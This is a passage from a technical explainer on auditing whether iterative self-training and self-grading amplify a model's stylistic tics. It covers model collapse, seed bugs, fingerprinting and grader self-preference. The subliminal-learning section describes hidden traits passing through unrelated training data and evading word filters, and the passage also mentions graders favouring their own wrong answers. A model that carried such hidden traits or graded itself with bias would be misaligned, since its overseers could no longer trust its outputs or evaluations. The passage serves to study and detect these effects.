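Growth is slower, but the tic still takes over in the end. In reset training, if the initial model's tic rate is p₀, the rate becomes

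p′ = (1 − e)p₀ + e[p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p)]

This is the anchor equation with h = 1 − e and a = p₀. If e = 0.8 and p₀ = 10%, the tic settles near 15%, as it did with a 20% anchor. Incomplete learning therefore limits the tic's growth in a pipeline that resets its weights, but only delays it in one that doesn't. The title of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests that a real model may also stop responding to repeated training, which only experiments over several rounds can test.

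Preference training can move a model much further in one round than the recursion allows. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with very many candidates, *t* rounds of selection have the same result as one ideal run of reinforcement learning whose penalty for drifting has weight 1/t. With a weight of 0.1, a single run could therefore match ten rounds of selection and raise the tic with a reward bonus of 0.2 from 10% to about 45%. DPO has the same optimum, so the calculation applies to it too. Actual training stops short of the optimum or misses it, but estimating the total change still requires knowing the strength of each round as well as the number of rounds.

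Rejection sampling breaks a different assumption because it keeps the highest-scoring answer instead of picking one at random in proportion to e^r. If the grader always scores answers with the tic above all others and the model writes four answers per prompt, the share of answers with the tic rises from 10% to 34% in one round. In practice, other differences between the answers also affect the scores, which weakens the selection for any single tic.

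An average rate can also mislead. If half the prompts draw out the tic 20% of the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is 10%, but the first round adds 0.8 points instead of the 0.9 calculated from the average. Under the recursion, the tic would never spread to the other half of the prompts. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the recursion can underestimate how widely a tic will spread. OpenAI's goblins, for example, spread to answers where the personality reward had never applied.

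The calculation also treats a tic as present or absent, but a model can use the same word five times in one answer. For such a tic, and for traits like answer length, the average amount per answer is a better measure than the share of answers affected. That average isn't capped at 100%, so it could keep rising after every answer contains the tic.

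## Ruling out other causes of narrowing, including model collapse

Even without a grader, a model's writing can become more uniform because of chance, sampling settings, badly seeded random numbers or repeated use of its own text as a prompt. An auditor who overlooks these causes might blame self-preference for an increasingly common tic and replace the grader without fixing the problem.

### Model collapse

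Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" identifies three errors that build up over generations of models trained on earlier models' output. A finite sample leaves out some of what a model could have written. A model may be unable to represent its data exactly, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure can also introduce errors, even with unlimited data.

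Sampling error alone can cause collapse. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 5,000 answers, and each round produces 2,000 answers for the next model to copy exactly. There is a 67% chance that none of them contains the phrase, and then no later model can write it. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop eventually produces the same output every time, and that the chance of any given output being the one that remains equals its original share of the answers. A disclaimer in 10% of answers would have a 10% chance of spreading to all of them and a 90% chance of disappearing.

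A grader, by contrast, pushes in a consistent direction. In the earlier example with q = 0.55, the tic that started at 10% would gain the same 0.9 percentage points in the first round however many answers the training set contained. Chance is as likely to lower the rate as to raise it, and its typical effect in one round is

√(p(1 − p)/M)

where *p* is the tic's rate and *M* is the number of answers in the training set. This comes to 0.7 points for 2,000 answers and 0.07 points for 200,000. With unlimited samples it would be zero, while the grader's effect would be unchanged. An auditor can therefore repeat the loop several times. Chance should raise the tic in some runs and lower it in others, but a grader that favors the tic should raise it in nearly all of them.

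Sampling error also takes a long time to remove common features. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. Sampling error is therefore a plausible explanation for the loss of rare words, but a poor one for a common tic that doubles in frequency within a few rounds of training on a large dataset.

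To test collapse in a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's small OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. Each new generation trained on the dataset written by the previous one. With no original text in the later rounds, the models still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. The decline was minor when the researchers mixed in 10% of the original data each time. Later work, including *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), also limits collapse by keeping real data alongside the generated data.

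By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later models wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling error that the theory describes. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search favors typical text in every round, so it could narrow a model's output even with unlimited data.

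### Sampling settings that favor typical text

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, explain why training on a model's own text need not narrow it. If p(*y*) is the model's probability of writing answer *y*, and the training data are exact random samples, the average first update is

Σ p(*y*) ∇log p(*y*) = ∇ Σ p(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights. Training on each answer makes the model more likely to produce that answer again, but on average these changes cancel out. Any systematic narrowing must therefore come from a departure from these conditions.

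The researchers looked for such departures by having Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions in each round and train on its answers. The model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, fell by 60% over four rounds. Most of the fall came from training on each answer twice, which pulled the model toward the answers it had happened to write. The rest came from top-p sampling, a common setting that discards the least probable tokens at each step. With top-p at 0.95, the model always wrote its most probable token whenever that token's probability was at least 95%. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and 90% after five rounds, so the narrowing reinforced itself.

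When the researchers removed both settings, entropy stayed almost constant. They ran this combination only once, and the answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about style in longer prose. Even so, an auditor should check both settings before concluding that a grader caused the narrowing.

Temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors probable tokens, can have a similar effect. A temperature of 0.7 turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into about 64–36, and a model that trains on the resulting text learns the stronger preference.

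### Replayed random numbers

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced a much faster loss of variety to random numbers. The study used eight pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote continuations of the openings of 4,200 Wikipedia paragraphs. A filter removed very short or repetitive texts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on 2,100 of the rest. The filter examined each text separately, so it couldn't detect a phrase that appeared in many texts.

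The researchers generated the text with vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a separate random number *x* from an exponential distribution for each token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to *x*. It picks a token with a 5% probability 5% of the time, as it should.

The problem arises when a developer gives a whole batch of requests the same seed, a number that makes random draws repeatable. vLLM then uses the same draws for every request. At the tenth token, for example, the word "in" gets the same *x* in every text, whatever the prompt. If a token has probability *p*, its chance of winning with a given draw is

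e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

With a draw of 0.05, a token with a 5% probability in every text would appear at that position in about 39% of them. In one batch from StableLM-2-1.6B, "in" appeared at the same position in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about five expected from its usual rate. Each text looks like a normal random sample, so only comparing texts reveals the problem.

Fine-tuning then makes the winning tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same tokens get the same favorable draws and win even more often. Liu and Han tested whether variety fell only when draws were both shared within a batch and reused in the next generation. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique, shown here before training and after three generations.

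| Seed rule | Same draws across the batch | Same draws every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Fresh | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Fixed per request | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when both conditions were present. Seven of the eight models fell to scores between 0.045 and 0.38 with replayed seeds but stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost little with either type of seed.

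In StableLM-2-1.6B, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. None of the prompts contained it. An auditor who counted this phrase would correctly report amplification, even though no grader had chosen it.

Correcting the seeds afterward only partly helped. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed but kept the third-generation weights, the phrase still appeared in 46% of texts. Some phrases also spread when each generation used a new shared seed. By the eighth generation, one phrase appeared in 15% of StableLM-3B's texts and another in 30% of Minitron-4B's.

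These experiments used a temperature of 1. At 0.7, the two StableLM models lost variety slowly, and replaying the seed made almost no difference. With independent seeds, the stock phrase "In addition to being" appeared in 2.0% of StableLM-2-1.6B's texts in the first generation and 6.3% in the third. The phrase looks much more like an ordinary tic than "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" does. Its rise fits the expected effect of a low temperature, although Liu and Han did not test that explanation.

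Three models became incoherent even with independent seeds, and the diversity score did not reflect this. Granite-3.3-2B produced word salad in the second generation. By the third, 93% of its texts contained long runs of symbols, yet its score was still 0.996. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B drifted into listing words and switching languages. The score for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.933 to 0.992 because nonsense rarely repeats. Perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2-large, did reflect the problem, rising to 2.6 times its initial value for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.5 times for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

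Liu and Han also found the seeding pattern in a model-collapse pipeline that Kazdan and colleagues published in 2025. The pipeline's script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time, requested 64 texts for each, and used one seed for the whole call. When Liu and Han ran such a call with a small substitute model, only 64 of the 4,096 texts were different. In one Gemma-2-27B dataset that Kazdan and colleagues had released, about three quarters of the 12,531 rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. The seeds probably explain those copies, but they don't explain all the duplicates. Liu and Han do not claim that the seeds account for the pipeline's published results.

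Most of Liu and Han's comparisons rest on a single run, and the models were small. But the differences are far larger than the 0.017 variation between repeated runs. The fault is also easy to avoid, since vLLM keeps requests independent if they have no seed or each has its own.

### Narrowing without training

A pipeline can also produce narrow text while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model talked to one another without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of their messages stayed close to where it began. The researchers measured meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, Reddit discussions between people, on the same topics and of the same length, ranged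 more widely.

None of the 13 interventions that Kong and colleagues tried reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its semantic diversity within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so counting different words would have been misleading. Mixing models from different families didn't fix the loss of variety, which also occurred when a single model read its own earlier text.

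The word "collapse" may overstate the change over time. A separate measure of the variety of meanings fell by only 0.020 between early and late rounds, whereas the gap between people and models in the Reddit comparison was 0.313. The models' conversations seem to have been narrow from early on. A classifier could still tell the models apart late in the conversations, so they kept distinct styles despite the narrower range of meanings.

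Images move more clearly toward common endpoints when models repeatedly generate and describe them. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) linked Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. LLaVA described each picture in 50 words or fewer, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers started from 100 varied prompts at each of seven temperatures and continued each run for 100 cycles. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

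The researchers grouped the final images from the 700 chains into 12 motifs, including lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The number is approximate because the clustering method assigns every image to a group, and separate analyses of each temperature found more groups. Still, the convergence also appeared with other pairs of models. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%.

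A short description omits most of a picture, and the image generator fills the gaps with whatever it usually draws. This could produce generic images even though neither model scores or ranks anything. Something similar could happen in text pipelines that feed a model's writing back into its prompt, such as long synthetic conversations or repeated revisions. It is much less likely when the model answers each new prompt once. If a pipeline does produce narrow text this way, the next model will train on it, and the narrowing may look like an effect of training.

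### Control runs

To find the cause of a narrowing style, an auditor can rerun the loop with one part changed.

| Control run | Change | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent seeds | Give every request its own seed | Effect of shared random draws |
| Exact sampling | Use temperature 1 without top-p, and train once on each answer | Effect of sampling settings and repeated fitting |
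| Random selection | Replace the grader's choices with random ones | Effect of the grader |
| No training | Repeat the generation steps with frozen weights | Feedback through prompts, and measurement noise |

An auditor should check the random seeds first, because a shared seed replays the same draws, which would distort all the other runs. A quick test is to count how many answers to different prompts begin with the same three words. In five of Liu and Han's models, the share was 6% to 9% with a shared seed and at most 0.3% with separate seeds. Chat models often begin with stock words such as "Sure", so the auditor should compare the count with that of an unseeded batch from the same model.

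The random-selection run needs the same candidates and the same amount of training as the graded run. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) makes this comparison for a method that ranks training examples, replacing the top-ranked examples with a random 20% and keeping the training budget fixed. When the comparison is about style, the random run should also keep the same number of answers to each prompt, since a different mix of topics could change the style. If the disclaimer's frequency rises from 10% to 23% with the grader and from 10% to 12% with random selection, the grader accounts for about 11 of the 13 points.

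Random choices are not always neutral in reinforcement learning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, other model families improved little or got worse.

One proposed cause is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this limit allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already probable. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% could rise to 60%, but a token at 1% could rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards might therefore strengthen a model's existing habits. Researchers disagree about how much clipping matters, and some attribute the gains from random rewards to test problems having appeared in the model's training data. *Probe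 with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the same model improved little when trained on general chat prompts, so the prompts matter too. An auditor should therefore expect that a tic can grow even in the random-reward run.

If the pipeline feeds generated text back into the prompt, the run without training shows how much narrowing occurs without any change to the weights. If every prompt is new, the frozen model should behave the same throughout, and any apparent change is measurement noise.

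That noise can be large. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking its most probable answer each time. Between the two tests, the model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of these changes came from the way the server grouped requests. When the researchers judged each problem by 128 sampled answers instead of one, only one apparent change remained. Measuring tic rates likewise requires many answers per prompt, and a frozen model to show how much the rate varies without training.

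Training results also vary from run to run. For one self-training method, Xu and colleagues found that the number of problems forgotten for each one learned ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training seeds. They recommend using at least three seeds, and an auditor should do this for both the graded and the random-selection runs.

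## Measuring a model's stylistic fingerprint and how it is inherited

An auditor has to show that a model has a recognizable style before showing that the style is getting stronger. One test is whether a classifier can be trained to identify which model wrote a text. The auditor can then use overuse ratios to find the words and phrases that the model uses more often than people do.

### Recognizing a model by its text

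Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. They used 10,000 answers from each model for training and another 1,000 for testing. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

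Related models were harder to tell apart. The classifier's accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, with chance at 25%. Sampling settings were much harder to identify. When the classifier had to tell which of two settings had produced a Llama answer, its accuracy was at most 59.6%, with chance at 50%.

To find out what the fingerprint consists of, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

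| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words in an answer destroys its sentences but keeps its vocabulary, so the shuffling results show that word choice alone is nearly enough to identify the model. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", for example, and Claude favored "according to" and "based on". Paraphrasing changes much of the wording but keeps an answer's points and roughly their order. Wording and content probably each carry enough information to identify the model, so a count of favorite words would miss part of the fingerprint. Sun and colleagues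 conclude from the paraphrase results that meaning matters more than exact word choice, but the shuffling results don't support that ranking.

Newer models also have fingerprints. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of DeepSeek-V4. A simple classifier identified which model wrote an answer with 81.4% accuracy, where chance is 12.5%. After the researchers paraphrased the answers, cut off their openings and endings, and removed formatting and punctuation, accuracy was still 55.9%.

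The classifier's success depended heavily on the type of task. On a new set of prompts, it identified 95% of answers to requests for arguments or advice but only 36% of rewritten texts. A rewriting prompt supplies most of the content, so the model has fewer choices. An auditor who tested only rewriting could wrongly conclude that a model had little style of its own.

### Overuse ratios

A classifier can show that a fingerprint exists without saying which phrases to watch. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, find them by comparing a model's writing with human writing. For a word or phrase *p*, the overuse ratio is

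ρ(*p*) = f_model(*p*) / f_human(*p*)

where *f* is the phrase's frequency in each collection of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 2,000 answers of 500 words each and uses "it's worth noting" 240 times. People answering similar questions use it 40 times in 5 million words. The model's rate is 240 per million words and the human rate is 8 per million, so the ratio is 30.

The ratio is unreliable for phrases that people rarely use. If the human text contained the phrase only twice, the ratio would be 600, but one more use would lower it to 400 and one fewer would raise it to 1,200. If the human text never contained the phrase, the ratio would be undefined. Antislop lists such phrases separately.

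Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit. In Gemma-3-12B's stories, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, partly because the name is rare among people. The phrase "heart hammered against ribs", counted without small words such as "against", was 1,192 times as frequent. A pattern enters a model's profile only if it appears in answers to at least three prompts, so a character's name repeated in a single story is not counted as a habit of the model.

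The choice of human text affects the result. Paech and colleagues used Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books for phrases, but for single words they used wordfreq, a general library of word frequencies. "Stammered" is more common in fiction than in general text, so its ratio of 2,043 probably exaggerates how much Gemma overuses it. They also warn that a list made from stories won't suit professional writing.

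An auditor who wants to know whether a tic is growing can avoid much of this problem. If the human baseline stays fixed, it cancels out when the auditor compares two rounds:

ρ_new / ρ_old = f_new / f_old

The baseline therefore determines which tics the auditor tracks, but not how fast they appear to grow.

### Removing overused phrases

Antislop can suppress a phrase while the model is writing. Simply banning the first token doesn't work well, because a ban on "catatonic" might also block every other word that begins with the token "cat". The Antislop Sampler waits until the whole phrase appears, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. With a ban strength *s* between 0 and 1, the new probability is

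p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

At *s* = 0.2, a token with a 99% probability falls to about 1% before the probabilities are rescaled. The model can still write the token if every other option is much less likely, so a user who asks for an essay about tapestries gets the word "tapestry". In tests, a strict ban removed every listed phrase, but backtracking cut writing speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

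To avoid this drawback, the researchers trained the model to suppress banned phrases. At each point where one would begin, their method, FTPO, raises the scores of several alternatives above that of the unwanted token and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. After the word "Princess" in a story, for example, training makes "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely than "Elara". Once an alternative leads by a set margin, the method stops widening the gap. The researchers also trained Gemma-3-12B with DPO on the same examples.

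| Version of Gemma-3-12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long-story score | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO did much less damage than DPO, but with 2,000 patterns banned, the long-story score still fell by about four points, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the two writing scores, so the small differences could reflect the graders' own biases. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test. Their pipeline profiles the model again after the first ban, since new overused phrases can emerge once the old ones are gone.

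### Inheriting a style from training text

Models can acquire each other's fingerprints through supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

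The second result is the stronger evidence of inheritance because both copies had the same starting weights and answered the same prompts. However, their training answers differed in content as well as style, so the classifier may have used either. No grader chose among the answers in these experiments, which show that a model can copy a fingerprint but not that the fingerprint grows stronger when copied.

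A model can also copy only part of another model's style. Modarres and colleagues compared three smaller models with the larger models they had learned from. Their classifier distinguished each smaller model from its larger one with 75%, 78% and nearly 100% accuracy.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines the experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats, for example, and then continues sequences of numbers. After a student model trains on those sequences, it favors cats more than before when asked about animals.

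*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter discarded the 23% to 38% of the number data that broke the required format, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. It adds that code and written reasoning could also transmit traits, and that transmission required the teacher and student to share a base model or have closely matched behavior.

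Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for the shared-base condition. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J describe how the outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that reduces the squared difference takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ, and

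Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the training data. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different. A model that trains on its own outputs, or on those of its predecessor, meets the condition of shared starting weights.

Later work shows that a shared base helps but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favored the target animal more than any student in a control group, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and training data order, only 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some of the strongest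 transfers between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

The base mattered less when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. In this setting, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and a shared base gave no consistent advantage.

Researchers disagree about what carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training data with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a sequence. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the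 whole model. Vo and colleagues cite two studies that found the effect reliably only with low-rank methods such as LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights of a small model.

Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, and trained the student on paraphrases screened to exclude any mention of the trait. Two of the five traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing a teacher's outputs destroys the signal. These results may be compatible if the effect depends on who writes the paraphrase, since a biased teacher can put its own signal into the new wording.

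These results suggest that a word filter may not fully remove a verbal tic. Suppose a developer deletes every training answer that contains the disclaimer from the blue-items example. The next model can't copy the disclaimer directly, but the remaining answers still come from a model that tends to write it, and they may pass on that tendency in other ways. This is an inference, because the experiments mostly tested preferences for animals and did not test verbal tics. A filter could still weaken a tic considerably.

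A word search can also miss an inherited trait. Vo and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for owls, then ran ten rounds of training on filtered numbers, starting each round from the original model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 56% after one round and 21% after ten. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), the tenth-round models never mentioned owls. Yet their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the preference. When the researchers added this difference to the original model's activity, it began to mention owls.

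*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also become more likely to express traits similar to the teacher's, so a test for one exact trait may miss part of what the student inherited.

### Comparing rounds

An auditor can combine the classifier and the overuse ratios in one procedure, most of which has to be in place before training starts.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that never enters the training data. Include several kinds of task, and test with and without the usual system prompt. Keep the sampling settings the same in every round.
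2. Collect answers from the original model and human answers to the same prompts. Train a classifier to tell them apart, test it on separate prompts, and then freeze it. Human answers are a better comparison than another model's, because different companies' models share some tics, which the classifier would then learn to ignore.
3. Draw up a tic list from the original model's overuse ratios, including close variants of each phrase. Then measure the starting rates on a fresh batch of answers. Some phrases will make the list because they happened to be unusually common in the first batch, and their rates would appear to fall if that batch were the baseline.
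4. After each round, run the frozen classifier and count the listed tics, both per answer and per thousand words. A model that writes longer answers will use most phrases more often per answer even if its style hasn't changed.
5. Compare each round with the original model as well as with the previous round.

Comparing each round with the original model matters because one round may change too little to detect. In the earlier calculation with a selection advantage of 0.55, a tic rose from 10% of answers to 10.9% after one round and 15.2% after five. With 1,000 independent answers per round, the standard error of each difference is about 1.4 or 1.5 points, so the change would be clear after five rounds but not after one. Modarres and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied a LoRA update at increasing strengths. The classifier steadily improved at distinguishing the altered Llama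 model from the original, but it could barely distinguish neighboring strengths.

A list of tics made before training can't include one that appears later, as "goblin" might have in ChatGPT. The auditor can look for new tics by computing overuse ratios for the latest model on half of the prompts and checking the results on the other half.

If the frozen classifier's accuracy rises, the model's answers have become easier to tell from human ones by features that already set the original model apart, as would happen if its style were amplified. But a classifier that starts at 97% accuracy has little room to improve, so the auditor should also track its average log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability it gives to the model as the source. An increase in P from 97% to 99.9% barely affects accuracy but raises the log-odds from 3.5 to 6.9.

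Accuracy can rise without the model's writing becoming less varied. A model that added the same sentence to every answer would be easy to identify even if the rest of its prose were as varied as before. The rise might also come from longer answers or more headings, which the auditor can check by removing the formatting and cutting all answers to the same length. Accuracy can also stay steady while the model's style changes, because the frozen classifier may not detect new stylistic patterns.

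Retraining the classifier each round to distinguish the latest model from the original would detect new habits but also harmless differences. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on identical data were distinguishable even when they differed only in their starting weights or in the order of the data. The auditor can separate such differences from the grader's effect by also applying the frozen classifier and tic list to the random-selection control run.

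## Testing whether a grader favours its own style

A training log shows how strongly a grader selects for a tic, but not why. Suppose a grader picks the blue-items answer with the disclaimer in 56% of the pairs where only one answer has it. Part of the six-point excess may come from better answers, and part from tastes that most graders share. To find the part that self-preference supplies, an auditor can have unrelated graders judge the same pairs and subtract:

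contribution of self-preference = q(own grader) − q(unrelated graders)

Published studies rarely measure this quantity. They usually test whether a model prefers its own answer to another model's, but in self-grading, the same model has often written both answers. The studies are still useful because they show how easily other things can be mistaken for self-preference.

### Why a model might prefer its own answers

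Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often a grader agrees with human voters when they prefer the grader's own answer and when they prefer another model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, which gives it a bias score of 0.52. However, GPT-4 had won 1,960 of these votes and lost 278, so its losses probably included a larger share of close calls and careless votes. An impartial grader would disagree with those more often too.

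A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

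It was much less reliable when its own answer was wrong, still preferring that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. These errors need not involve style. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it can misunderstand it the same way while grading, and will then grade its wrong answer as correct.

Another explanation is that models recognize their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated in experiments on news summaries. The correlation doesn't show that one causes the other, and Wataoka and colleagues point out that the study included no comparison with human graders.

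*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reran the summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better, and looked at cases where the grader's own summary was worse. On one news dataset, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a 49% chance of being better, about 18 percentage points lower than the chance it gave other models' worse summaries. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same pattern, and so did both models on a second dataset. These results show no favoritism for recognition to explain, although each rests on fewer than 200 summaries and on GPT-5's opinion of them.

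The familiarity explanation relies on perplexity. For a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Within a group, four of the six models they could test picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship, but the evidence is only correlational, and low-perplexity answers may share other features, such as conventional formatting.

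### Correcting for quality

The simplest correction is to compare a model's verdicts on its own work with those of neutral graders. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the neutral panel. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. Without the panel, Qwen's figure would suggest mild self-preference, because Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%.

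In the same study, small models appeared far more biased than large ones, but a very small model may just be a poor grader. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave itself a win rate 41.7 points above the panel's figure, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. If the panel gave the smaller model a win rate of 8%, it could show a gap of 42 points by picking winners at random, since that would give it a win rate of about 50%.

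Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this problem. They took cases where a grader's own answer was worse than a reference answer, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. The measure of self-preference is

excess = P(grader picks its own worse answer) − P(grader picks another model's worse answer)

A grader that guesses will guess in both cases, so its excess should be near zero. The table gives some of the results. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test, and AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

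| Grader | Task | Chance given to own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | −6.5 points | 2,259 |
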